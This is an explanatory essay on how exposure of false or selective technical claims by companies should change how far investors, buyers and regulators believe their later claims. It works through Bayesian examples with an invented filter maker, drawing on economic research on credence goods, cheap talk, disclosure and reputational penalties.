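# How a reputation for misrepresentation affects trust and verification in corporate technical claims

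## What counts as a misleading technical claim, and who relies on it

A technical claim is a company's statement about its product, its process or the result of a test. For example, a drug maker might report that a trial met its goal, a car maker that an engine stays within an emissions limit, or an AI company that its newest model passed a set of safety tests. Most people who hear such a claim have to judge it without having checked it. Pension funds buy the company's shares, hospitals buy the drug, and agencies license the engine on the basis of claims they haven't checked themselves.

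Some technical claims are false, and some of the firms that made them knew it, or would have known if they had looked. A firm that does this a few times gets a reputation for misrepresentation. Its audience then has to decide how much less to believe it and what to look at instead of its word, since a firm that misled people last year may well be telling the truth today. Answering these questions takes a few concepts, mostly from economics, and an invented example to apply them to. In the example, a company called Tarnwell makes a water filter for kitchen taps and prints on the box that the filter removes 99% of the lead in drinking water.

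### Why outsiders know less than the firm

Because Tarnwell has a laboratory and its customers do not, it knows more than they do about the quality of what it sells. Economists call this an information asymmetry. The standard account of the damage it can do is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one).

In Akerlof's model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see quality, every car could be sold at a price that suited both sides. But they cannot, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75, which is less than the price. Lowering the price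 does not help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then drop out too, so nobody buys at any price.

Akerlof concluded from this that the loss from dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers overpay and the honest trade that never happens because buyers cannot tell honest sellers from the rest. A rival whose filter really removes 99% of lead cannot charge more for it while Tarnwell prints the same number on a worse filter.

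The buyer of a used car eventually discovers its quality, but many technical claims concern qualities that the buyer never discovers. A customer can see the size of a Tarnwell filter in the shop and learn within a week of use whether it slows the tap. But lead in water has no taste or colour, so a household could use the filter for ten years without learning whether it removed the lead. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called products and services with such qualities credence goods. They added this category to an earlier classification of search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection, and experience goods, which a buyer can judge by use.

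*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, customers do not know what they need. For example, a driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with electricity from a low-emissions source. Technical claims mostly fall into the second category. *Credence attributes*, a paper by the Australian regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria, gives free-range farming and carbon footprints as further examples, and notes that buyers who care about such things have trouble telling honest claims from dishonest ones.

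Sellers do exploit the advantage, at least in the markets researchers have studied. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review the field evidence, most of it from repairs, medicine and transport. In one set of undercover taxi rides, about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% asked for more than the distance justified. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, show that the competitive repair market they model has no equilibrium free of fraud. However, they assume that reputation plays no role, so their model describes a market in which customers cannot hold a seller's past against it.

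### Five kinds of failed claim

When a technical claim fails, people tend to say that the company lied. Sometimes it did. The same disappointment can come about in at least five ways, and Tarnwell could manage all of them with one filter:

- An honest error. The laboratory measures 99% with a meter that a supplier had calibrated wrongly. The true figure is 91%. Tarnwell had made the usual checks, and it corrects the box when it finds the fault.
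- A false statement. The laboratory measures 91% and Tarnwell prints 99%.
- A true but selective statement. The laboratory tests the filter in six kinds of water. It removes 99% of the lead in soft water and about 70% in the other five, and Tarnwell prints "99% in laboratory tests".
- A forecast that failed. Tarnwell announces that next year's cartridge will last twelve months. The finished cartridge lasts eight.
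- A commitment later dropped. Tarnwell promises to publish test results for every batch for five years, and stops after two.

A misrepresentation is a claim that gives a false picture, through falsehood, selection or omission, when the firm knew or should have known the picture was false. Printing 99% after measuring 91% qualifies. The soft-water figure also qualifies, although it is true, because it will mislead households with hard water and Tarnwell has the results that would correct that impression. The claim based on the bad meter does not qualify if Tarnwell took ordinary care, but it starts to if a technician reported odd readings in March and nobody followed them up. The definition includes "should have known" so that a firm cannot protect itself by not looking.

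A forecast or commitment concerns the future, so it cannot be false about its subject on the day the firm makes it, but it does imply something about the present. A forecast of twelve months implies that the firm believes the number and has some basis for it, and a promise implies that the firm means to keep it. If Tarnwell's engineers had already told management that eight months was the limit, the forecast misrepresented what the firm knew. Otherwise, the miss is evidence about Tarnwell's skill at prediction. A dropped commitment is a good reason to put less weight on the firm's next promise, but a much weaker reason to doubt its laboratory reports. How the firm drops the commitment also matters, because continuing to print "we publish every batch" in year three is a false statement, whereas announcing the change and giving a reason is not.

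A failed claim is evidence of dishonesty only to the extent that dishonest firms produce such failures more often than honest ones, which can also have faulty meters in their laboratories. Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in, determines how far belief should then move. Since outsiders can rarely see what a firm knew, they often have to look for patterns. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues in which one patient, who needed no dental treatment, visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them recommended treatment, and the experimenters classed all 50 recommendations as fraudulent. Some may have been honest mistakes, since dentists misread X-rays. But the rate was significantly higher when the patient presented as someone of low socio-economic status, and misreading an X-ray should not depend on the patient's income.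 An innocent explanation is still possible (a dentist might treat early if the patient seems unlikely to come back), but it also has to account for this difference.

The equivalent pattern for a company is a run of errors that all make it look better. Honest people can produce such a run by checking bad results harder than good ones. For example, researchers who expect to measure 99% will check the meter if they get 85%, but probably not if they get 99%. The pattern suggests carelessness at least, and whether it amounts to more depends on what the company did once someone pointed it out.

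Selective claims often work, although in theory they should not. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the seller with the best results will publish them. Buyers will then assume that silent sellers have worse results, so the next best will publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review this argument in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* and give reasons it often fails in practice: sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad results, and add complexity. They note that AI suppliers can promote favourable benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models) and under-report limitations and safety risks. Tarnwell's customers cannot draw conclusions from its silence about hard water if they do not know that it ran six tests.

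Incomplete information can be well worth having. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants decided over ten rounds whether to hand a task to one of a pool of AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had one score for accuracy and another for the quality of its data, which stood for how well it would generalise. Participants who saw only the accuracy score chose considerably better than those who saw neither score, by enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the pool. But the researchers had fixed in advance which score everyone would see. Tarnwell picks its number after looking at all six, which makes that number a much worse guide to the other five.

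### Who relies on the claim

The audiences that matter most are investors, buyers and regulators. They hear the same claim and can respond in roughly the same four ways, but they stand to lose different things.

| | Investors | Buyers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they stand to lose | Capital, if the share price rested on the claim | The purchase price, and whatever depends on the product working | Public safety, and their own authority |
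| Discount the claim | Value the firm as if the filter removed 90% | Assume a weaker filter | Set limits with a wider margin |
| Demand proof | Ask for the test data before investing | Ask for an outside laboratory's certificate | Order tests and inspect records |
| Charge more | Require a higher return | Insist on a lower price or a guarantee | Impose fees, deposits or closer supervision |
| Leave | Sell, or decline to invest | Switch supplier | Refuse or withdraw approval |

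Unlike the other two, the regulator cannot take its business elsewhere. It also acts for people who may never have dealt with the firm, such as children in a flat where the landlord fitted the filter. But it often has legal powers to compel answers, which the others mostly lack.

Each of these responses has a drawback. Discounting every firm's claims by the same amount penalizes the honest ones, which is the problem Akerlof described. Charging more can also go wrong for someone who cannot tell good risks from bad. Akerlof's example is credit in India, where large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10% and village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. Despite the gap in rates, a middleman who borrowed from the banks and lent in the villages was apt to lose money, because he did not know the borrowers as the moneylender did and attracted the ones who would not repay. An investor who asks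 for an extra return from every company in a sector, without knowing which are honest, may likewise drive the better companies to raise money elsewhere.

The threat that customers will leave is the oldest recognized discipline on sellers. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) study deals in which only the threat of ending the relationship holds the parties to their promises. They think this is most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. But while a customer notices a bad hamburger, a household doesn't notice lead in its water, and if it is content with its filter it has no reason to switch. For credence qualities such as lead removal, the threat to leave is effective only if someone tests the water.

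### Trust and verification

Here, trusting a firm means relying on its word, while verifying a claim means relying on something the firm does not control. Philosophers have long worried about relying on other people's word, a problem they discuss under the heading of testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an enormous number of our beliefs come from what other people assert, yet a speaker's word alone does not seem enough to justify them. Hardly anyone concludes that we should stop believing each other, but the worry is more pressing when the speaker gains from being believed, as a firm nearly always does.

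Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* by advising readers to ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one in their car. The old part is some evidence that the mechanic did the work, and a customer who can assess the damage may also learn whether the work was necessary. This verification is partial because the mechanic chooses which old part to hand over.

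The remedies Akerlof lists for uncertain quality fall at different points between trust and verification. Buyers who rely on a brand name are trusting the firm, though they can retaliate by not buying again. With a licence, they rely on someone else's judgement. With a guarantee, they need not believe the claim, only that the firm will pay if it proves false. Tarnwell could offer a very generous guarantee at little cost, because customers would have to discover the lead before they could ask for the money.

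Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compared several such arrangements in an experiment where 936 participants traded as buyers and sellers under sixteen combinations of rules. Liability, a rule that sellers must supply a quality sufficient for the buyer's need, had a crucial effect on how well the market worked. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect, as did letting them see which quality they had received. But buyers in the reputation condition knew only their own history with a seller, not how it had treated others, so the result is weak evidence about firms with a public record. Seeing which quality you received is also much narrower than verification in general, since these buyers still did not know which quality they had needed. Finally, the rules enforced liability perfectly, whereas in an ordinary market someone first has to detect the failure.

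Independent verification is a check by a party that does not gain from the claim being true. A buyer who accepts an outside laboratory's certificate still has to trust the laboratory, and probably also has to trust Tarnwell to have sent it an ordinary filter off the production line. Certificates differ greatly in how much of this trust they require, and the conditions for a good check mostly serve to reduce it.

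### How well established a case is

Accusations of misrepresentation vary as much in quality as the claims they concern. Four labels help to keep them apart.

A case is adjudicated when a court, or an agency that can make binding findings, has ruled the claim false or misleading. It is admitted when the firm itself has said so in a guilty plea, a corrected filing or a public statement. It is alleged when someone, such as a prosecutor, rival, journalist or former employee, has made the accusation and the firm has neither conceded it nor lost a ruling on it. It is inferred when an outsider has concluded from other evidence that the claim was false, as when a university laboratory buys ten Tarnwell filters and measures 91%.

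These labels do not simply rank cases by certainty. The university's measurement could be better evidence about the lead than a court's judgment between two opposing experts. But it cannot show what Tarnwell knew, and without that we cannot distinguish the bad meter from the false number on the box. The case of the 50 Swiss dentists is inferred for the same reason. Admissions can also be narrow. If a firm concedes that a figure was wrong but denies that anyone knew, the error is admitted and the dishonesty is still only alleged. Settlements cause the most confusion. If a firm pays a large sum without admitting or denying the charge, the misconduct is still only alleged, even if the payment may make the firm look guilty.

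The label therefore applies to a single accusation about a single claim, and it should not depend on the firm's size or popularity. It can change later if an appeal court overturns a ruling or the company admits what it had denied.

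## How far a past false claim should lower belief in the next one

Suppose an independent laboratory finds that a Tarnwell filter falls well short of the 99% lead removal printed on its box. A year later, Tarnwell releases a new filter with the same claim. How much the first result should lower a buyer's belief in the new claim depends on how often such filters work, how often honest firms make mistakes, and how likely it was, before the test, that Tarnwell was dishonest. With a number for each of these, the buyer can calculate the reduction using Bayes' rule.

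### A worked example

This example assumes that 60% of new filters of this kind remove 99% of the lead. This is the base rate, the probability that such a claim is true before anyone considers the firm's word. The example also assumes two kinds of firm. An honest firm claims success whenever its filter works. When its filter fails, it admits the failure 95% of the time and mistakenly claims success the other 5%. An opportunistic firm always claims success. Buyers start out 90% sure that Tarnwell is honest.

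The easiest way to see what follows is to count across 1,000 hypothetical firms that look just like Tarnwell from outside, each with one new filter.

| | 900 honest firms | 100 opportunistic firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter works, firm claims success | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Filter fails, firm claims success | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Filter fails, firm admits it | 342 | 0 | 342 |

Between them the firms make 658 claims of success, of which 600 are true. A buyer should therefore give a claim from Tarnwell a probability of 600/658, or about 91%. This is Tarnwell's credibility, the probability an outsider should give to a claim because this firm made it. Bayes' rule gives the same number:

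P(true | claim) = 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.6 / 0.658 = 0.912

The 0.62 is how often an honest firm claims success, rightly or wrongly (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05).

Now the laboratory reports that the filter fails. Tarnwell must be one of the 58 firms in the second row, and only 18 of those are honest:

P(honest | false claim) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.018 / 0.058 = 0.310

It can help to think in odds. Before the report, the odds were 9 to 1 that Tarnwell was honest. An opportunistic firm makes a false claim 40% of the time and an honest one 2% of the time, which is a ratio of 20 to 1, so the odds are now 9 to 20. To find out how far to believe the next claim, the buyer puts the new probability into the first formula:

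P(true | next claim) = 0.6 / (0.31 × 0.62 + 0.69 × 1) = 0.6 / 0.882 = 0.680

One exposed false claim has cut the probability that Tarnwell is honest from 90% to 31%, but belief in its next claim has only fallen from 91% to 68%. A second would reduce the probability of honesty to about 2% and belief to just over 60%. Further false claims could lower belief only to the base rate of 60%, the share of these filters that work whoever makes them, because a known opportunist's claim carries no information.

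However, the base rate has to come from a source other than the firm. If buyers got the 60% from Tarnwell's own published results, the laboratory's report is a reason to lower that figure too. Belief can also fall below the base rate if a firm is more likely to claim success for its bad products than for its good ones, perhaps because the good ones sell without such claims.

The size of the drop also depends on what the exposure established. The laboratory's finding is an inferred case, so Tarnwell may have made an honest mistake. If Tarnwell then admits that its managers measured 91% and printed 99% anyway, that possibility is ruled out and belief in the next claim drops to 60%. If there is only an allegation, and a buyer thinks it as likely to be right as wrong, the probability that Tarnwell is honest is halfway between 90% and 31%, and belief in the next claim is about 78%.

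The 5% error rate also matters. If honest firms never made mistakes, a single false claim would prove that Tarnwell was opportunistic. If honest firms mistakenly claimed success in 20% of their failures, Tarnwell would still be 64% likely to be honest after the laboratory's report. Opportunistic firms are therefore hardest to detect in fields where honest firms often make mistakes. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) find that opportunistic insiders and market gurus with noisy private information can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because any bad tip could have been an honest mistake.

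### What rebuilds trust

Suppose Tarnwell's next five filters all work, and the laboratory confirms its claim of success for each one. In this model, Tarnwell stays at 31%, because an opportunist with a working filter would have made the same claim. In the first row of the table, 540 of the firms that claim success for a working filter are honest and 60 are opportunistic, which is the same 9 to 1 ratio that buyers started with.

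Opportunists claim success more often than honest firms do, so an unconfirmed claim from Tarnwell lowers the probability that the firm is honest from 31% to 22%. If the laboratory confirms the claim, that probability returns to 31%.

This result assumes that buyers see what happened to every filter, including the failures, and that honest firms are no better than opportunists at making filters. Either assumption may not hold. If buyers saw only a sample of the firm's claims and did not know how many failures it had admitted, each true claim would count in its favour, because 97% of an honest firm's claims are true, compared with 60% of an opportunist's. If honest firms made better filters, a run of good products would be some evidence of honesty.

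An admitted failure has a much larger effect. All 342 firms in the third row are honest, so according to the table, buyers could be certain that Tarnwell is honest the first time it announces that a filter has failed. This is too generous, because an opportunist who understood the table would occasionally admit a failure to appear honest.

So let the opportunist admit half its failures, chosen at random. This changes most of the numbers:

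| | Opportunist never admits failure | Opportunist admits half its failures |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim, before any exposure | 91% | 94% |
| Probability of honesty after one exposed false claim | 31% | 47% |
| Belief in the next claim | 68% | 84% |
| Probability of honesty after one later admission | 100% | 63% |
| Probability of honesty after four later admissions | 100% | 92% |

Claims are more reliable in the second column because the opportunist now tells the truth more often. A false claim is also weaker evidence of opportunism, since an opportunist is now only ten times as likely as an honest firm to make one. But admissions are now much weaker evidence of honesty. An honest firm admits a failure in 38% of cases and an opportunist in 20%, so each admission multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.9, and Tarnwell needs four admissions to get back above 90%. True claims still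 have no effect, because both kinds of firm claim success whenever the filter works.

A clever opportunist would admit the failures that harm it least. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person of uncertain motives. Because only actions can demonstrate reliability, that person benefits from building a reputation by behaving reliably, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. Tarnwell might be honest about a shower filter that hardly anyone buys and save its one lie for the kitchen filter that earns most of its money. If an opportunist admits failures in the shower filter as often as an honest firm does, buyers can't use those admissions to distinguish the two. Buyers should give most weight to the admissions an opportunist would have been most tempted to avoid.

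The same principle applies to kept promises. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a player who announces what it will do and then does it or does not. When observers think an opportunist would probably have broken its word, keeping it raises the probability that the player is honest. If Tarnwell has promised to publish every batch result and does so in a year when the results are terrible, it earns trust that publishing good results could not have earned. But Fudenberg and colleagues also show that a player who makes announcements without being sure what will be feasible may expect its reputation to decline, even if it keeps its word whenever it can.

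### Why a firm's word carries any weight

An opportunist's claim is worthless in this example because the opportunist would make it whatever the truth was. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel give the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number, such as the quality of a filter, and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender in equilibrium reveals at most which of several ranges the number lies in.

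For instance, let quality be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose Tarnwell would like buyers to think its filter is 0.1 better than it is, a bias of 0.1. If Tarnwell reported exact figures, it would add 0.1 to each, and buyers would learn to subtract it. But it can credibly say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. Buyers then take "low" to mean 0.15 on average and "high" to mean 0.65. Tarnwell would like buyers to rate a filter of exactly 0.3 at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. Honest communication can support at most two ranges with a bias of 0.1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can support only one, and buyers learn nothing from the message.

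How much a firm can communicate by talk alone therefore depends on how far its interests differ from the listener's. The 2024 lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when sender and receiver want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. They also show that when the two have directly opposed interests, no equilibrium leaves them better off than "babbling", in which the receiver ignores whatever the sender says. A firm that wants buyers to think as highly as possible of every filter, good or bad, is close to the second case.

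Such a firm is worth listening to because it may be honest and because it wants buyers to listen again next year. Dividing firms into two kinds is crude. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) allows several types of sender, each with a different private cost of lying, but it still defines a sender's reputation as the probability the receiver assigns to one of those types. Tarnwell's 90% and 31% are probabilities of this kind.

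A receiver can keep senders honest by threatening to ignore them forever if they are caught lying, provided they take the threat seriously. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) questions whether they would when the receiver has no other source of information. After a lie, both sides lose by never communicating again. Since they can talk freely, they will be tempted to agree on a fresh start, and a sender who foresees this has less to fear from being caught. The paper's main theorem is that if agreements must withstand this temptation, the receiver always ends up measurably short of the best outcome the threat could have secured. An expert with no rivals can therefore expect some forgiveness, whether or not it deserves any. The obvious remedy is for the receiver to find a second source.

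### When silence is bad news

A firm with a record of misleading people may say less. Whether buyers should hold this against the firm depends on what they think it knows. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of direct communication into two families. In cheap talk models, people can say anything. In the other family, which began with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), people can withhold information but cannot lie, because whatever they disclose comes with proof. The argument that all but the worst firms will publish, so buyers can assume the worst of a silent one, comes from this second family.

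Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, pointed out that a firm may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Suppose a test scores filters from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and a quarter of firms have not run it and cannot prove that they have no result. Of twelve such firms, three have no result, and their filters would score 50 on average. Of the nine with results, three have scores below 33, averaging about 17. If those three stay silent, the six silent firms average about 33, so buyers should assume that score for any silent firm. A firm with a score of 40 then gains by publishing and a firm with 30 does not, so no firm has a reason to change its choice. Half of the silent firms are hiding a low score, but buyers cannot tell which ones.

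The charitable reading, that a silent firm has no score to report, gets weaker as the test becomes more common. If only one firm in a hundred had not run it, buyers should value silence at about 9. Silence is therefore strong evidence of a bad score when the test is routine or required by law, but very weak evidence when the test was invented last month. A firm's history also matters. If Tarnwell once hid five of its six results, buyers have reason to think it is more likely to be hiding a score now than to have none.

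### How far the damage should spread

Exposure of a false claim should also lower belief in claims about the firm's other products, and in claims by other firms, to the extent that they share whatever caused the first false claim. If the managers who approved the false figure for the kitchen filter also approve every figure for the shower filter, the full reduction applies, and buyers should have 68% confidence in a claim about the shower filter. If there is only an even chance that the two share a cause, confidence should be about 78%. For a rival company with a one in ten chance of sharing the cause, perhaps because both firms use the same testing contractor, confidence should fall from 91% to about 88%.

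A buyer can often find out something about what caused a past false claim and whether the same cause affects the next one. A badly calibrated meter affects everything the firm measured with it, including products that nobody wanted to exaggerate. A sales bonus tied to performance claims affects every product it covers. Replacing the chief executive should restore belief only if the chief executive was the cause, and will do little if the bonus scheme remains.

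One firm's exposure is weak evidence about a rival, but several exposures may show that buyers were too optimistic about the whole industry. In the worked example, about 9% of claims are false. If someone checked a large random sample of the industry's claims and found 20% false, about 66% of firms would have to be honest, not 90%, and buyers should give an untested firm's claim an 80% chance of being true, even if nobody has ever accused that firm.

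This is unfair to the honest firms, and it can also change how they behave. Tirole gives the standard account in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; journal publication 1996). He argues that a group's reputation matters because outsiders see individual behaviour imperfectly. Outsiders who saw it perfectly would not need the group's record, and members whose behaviour could not be seen at all would have no reason to protect that record. A car buyer, for example, does not know who built the car and so relies on the brand, while the firm does know and can fire careless workers.

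In Tirole's main model, which is about corruption, some agents are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when they gain from it. People who deal with an agent may discover that the agent has cheated before, and they offer better work to agents they trust. Tirole then raises the gain from cheating for a single period before returning it to normal. In his example, which he cautions is not a general result, the group never recovers. Those who cheated have damaged their records, so they have less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers have clean records, but nobody can tell that they are new, so people suspect them too for a long time. Honesty then brings them too little benefit to be worthwhile, so they cheat as well, which keeps later newcomers under suspicion. A one-period crackdown does not undo this, because outsiders change their minds only after a minimum number of clean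 periods in a row.

Levin (2009), in *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, adds chance events to the model and finds the same persistence. A group with a good name can keep it while conditions get worse, and a group with a bad name may not benefit when conditions improve. Tirole's analysis of newcomers suggests that a firm's new managers may conclude that honesty won't benefit them unless outsiders can see that they are new and behave differently.

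### How people react to broken trust

Experiments suggest that people make some of the same distinctions as the worked example, though not always for good reasons. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched an interview video in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough (a lapse of competence), and in the other she had done it on purpose (a lapse of integrity). She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

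Whether an apology or a denial worked better depended on the accusation. After the accusation of incompetence, students rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. After the accusation of dishonesty, the ratings were 2.73 for the apology and 4.39 for the denial. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge character. People treat one success as good evidence of ability, because an incompetent person could not have managed it, and they forgive the odd failure. But they treat one dishonest act as good evidence that a person is dishonest, and give honest acts little weight because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

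For honesty, this is close to the result of applying Bayes' rule to Tarnwell, where one false claim was strong evidence and a confirmed true one was none. The experiment is also consistent with the other half of the example, in which admissions rebuild trust. Tarnwell admitted to failed filters, which are lapses of competence, and the apology did work better in the experiment when the lapse was one of competence. Admitting to a deliberate lie removes the innocent explanation in both the model and the experiment.

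This gives a guilty firm a reason to deny wrongdoing. In a second study, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the applicant either guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty of deliberate misreporting, students rated her integrity at 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had apologised, so she was rated no lower for integrity after a false denial than after an apology. But students were less willing to hire her if she had denied it (2.82) than if she had apologised (4.07). The students were judging one stranger in a short video, and the researchers note that organisations can respond in ways a job applicant can't, such as firing people or setting up oversight committees.

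*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested whether good behaviour can repair damaged trust over time. Its 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with the same partner. In each round, the participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, who then received $18 and decided how much to return. The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each later round. Half the participants also received messages before the first two rounds in which the partner falsely promised to return $12.

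The false promises initially made participants more likely to pass the money, by 35 percentage points in round 2 among those who got no later message. By round 6, the deceived participants in this group were 36 points less likely to pass it than those whose partner had been just as greedy but had not lied, and the modeled long-run gap was 37 points. Trust largely recovered when greedy partners who had not lied began to behave fairly. Before round 3, some partners also promised to return $9 from then on. This promise raised passing in that round by 58 points among participants who had not been deceived, but earlier deception reduced that increase by 51 points. An apology had no significant effect.

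The partner in this experiment earned about $12 a round in the first two rounds by lying, compared with about $8 without lying. Projected long-run earnings were about $5 with lying and $8 without. A partner who planned to leave after round 2 would have earned more by lying, as Sobel's model would suggest.

It is hard to say whether the participants were too suspicious. A selfish partner might also return $9 so that the participant would keep passing money, so fair rounds were weak evidence that the partner had changed. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that their design favoured the recovery of trust, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their $6. A household that switches from Tarnwell to another brand never finds out whether Tarnwell's next filter worked.

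### Is it fair to judge a claim by its source?

Logic textbooks warn against arguing ad hominem, which means attacking the person who makes a claim instead of the claim itself. Doubting a company's new claim because of its past false ones may look like the same mistake. Whether Tarnwell's new filter removes lead depends on what is inside it, not on what the company printed on a box last year.

The objection is right when people can inspect the evidence. If a chemist can check every step of a calculation Tarnwell publishes, Tarnwell's record is irrelevant to whether the calculation is correct. The same is true when a household tests its own water with a reliable kit. It is also a mistake to conclude from Tarnwell's past lying that the new filter does not work, since even a known opportunist's filters work 60% of the time in the example.

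A number on a box gives the buyer no evidence to inspect beyond the fact that Tarnwell printed it. How strongly that fact supports the number depends on how often Tarnwell prints such numbers when they are false. Asking about Tarnwell's record is therefore part of assessing the evidence, just as asking about a meter's error rate is part of assessing its reading.

Most real claims can be only partly checked. A buyer with Tarnwell's full test report can check the arithmetic and the choice of method, but not whether the cartridge came off the ordinary production line or whether the company ran five other tests that it didn't report. The company's record is relevant to the source of the cartridge and the possibility of unreported tests, but not to the arithmetic. A critic who brings up that record should be able to say which of these it puts in doubt.

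## How investors respond to firms caught misleading them

When a listed company is caught misrepresenting something, investors put a price on the damage, often within a day. If they learn that Tarnwell printed a false figure, they estimate how much the discovery will cost it, including the sales it will lose because people no longer take its word. Because investors have their own money at stake and share prices are public, the fall in price is a useful measure of lost trust, provided one can separate that from the other reasons for the fall.

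### How to measure a reputational penalty

When a firm is exposed for misleading investors, its shares may fall that day just because the whole market fell. To allow for this, researchers run an event study. They use past prices to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, calculate the return this pattern implies for the day, and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return. If Tarnwell's shares fall 12% on a day when their usual pattern implies a fall of 2%, the abnormal return is −10%.

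Part of an abnormal loss is a correction, because investors had valued the firm on false information. Another part is the money they expect it to pay in fines and lawsuits. The reputational penalty is whatever these do not explain:

Reputational penalty = abnormal loss − correction of inflated value − fines − lawsuit settlements

Suppose a company called Tarnwell has $100 million in assets but reports $110 million, and investors value such companies at one and a half times their book value. Investors then value Tarnwell at $165 million when they should value it at $150 million, so exposure would cost it $15 million even if nobody fined, sued or distrusted it. If its value falls by $61 million, and investors expect $5 million in fines and settlements, the remaining $41 million is the reputational penalty. It represents the sales Tarnwell will lose and the higher prices that lenders and suppliers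 will charge it.

### What false accounts cost a firm

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, made this calculation for American companies with false or badly kept accounts. Outsiders can no more check a company's accounts than its technical claims. The sample is all 585 enforcement actions that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002 under the relevant provisions. Since 1977 the SEC has not had to prove intent in such cases, and 131 of the 585 involved no fraud charge. SEC cases can also end in settlements, so the cases differ in how guilty the companies were and in how fully their guilt was proved.

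The legal penalties were mostly small. Regulators fined only 47 of the firms, and the median fine was $890,000. Even including the much larger sums from shareholder lawsuits, penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm.

Shares had an average one-day abnormal return of −25% after the event that first drew the SEC's attention, which was most often the company's own disclosure of an accounting problem. Platinum Software's shares fell 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it had to restate its results. Shares fell again, by an average of 14% when firms announced investigations and 9% when investors filed lawsuits. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns on all such days for the 384 firms with enough data. The total averaged −38% per firm, and the combined loss was $152.5 billion.

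| Part of the loss | Billions of dollars | Share of the loss | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of inflated value | 37.4 | 25% | $1.00 |
| Fines and lawsuit settlements | 13.6 | 9% | $0.36 |
| Reputational penalty | 101.5 | 67% | $2.71 |

A firm that had inflated its value by a dollar lost that dollar and about three more. The reputational penalty was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. The reputational penalty was even larger, at $3.83 per dollar of inflated value, among the 194 firms that survived the enforcement process as independent companies.

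These figures are based on total dollars, so they mainly reflect the largest cases. The average firm lost $397 million, but the median firm lost only $21 million. By this calculation, 78 of the 384 firms had no reputational loss, so a heavy penalty is usual but far from certain.

Reputation accounted for more of the loss at firms that spent money on research and development or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. The statistical evidence for this is fairly weak, but Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation predicts it, because such firms depend on promises that are hard to write into a contract. Companies that make technical claims are often of this kind.

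### What the method may miscount

Karpoff and colleagues estimate the reputational penalty by subtraction, so their figure includes any other losses they did not subtract. They acknowledge that it covers the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, neither of which is lost trust. Exposure may also reveal that the business is weaker than investors thought, since managers have more reason to inflate profits when the true ones are poor. Investors will then correct the past figures and also expect less growth, and some of the resulting fall in value will be included in the estimate of lost reputation.

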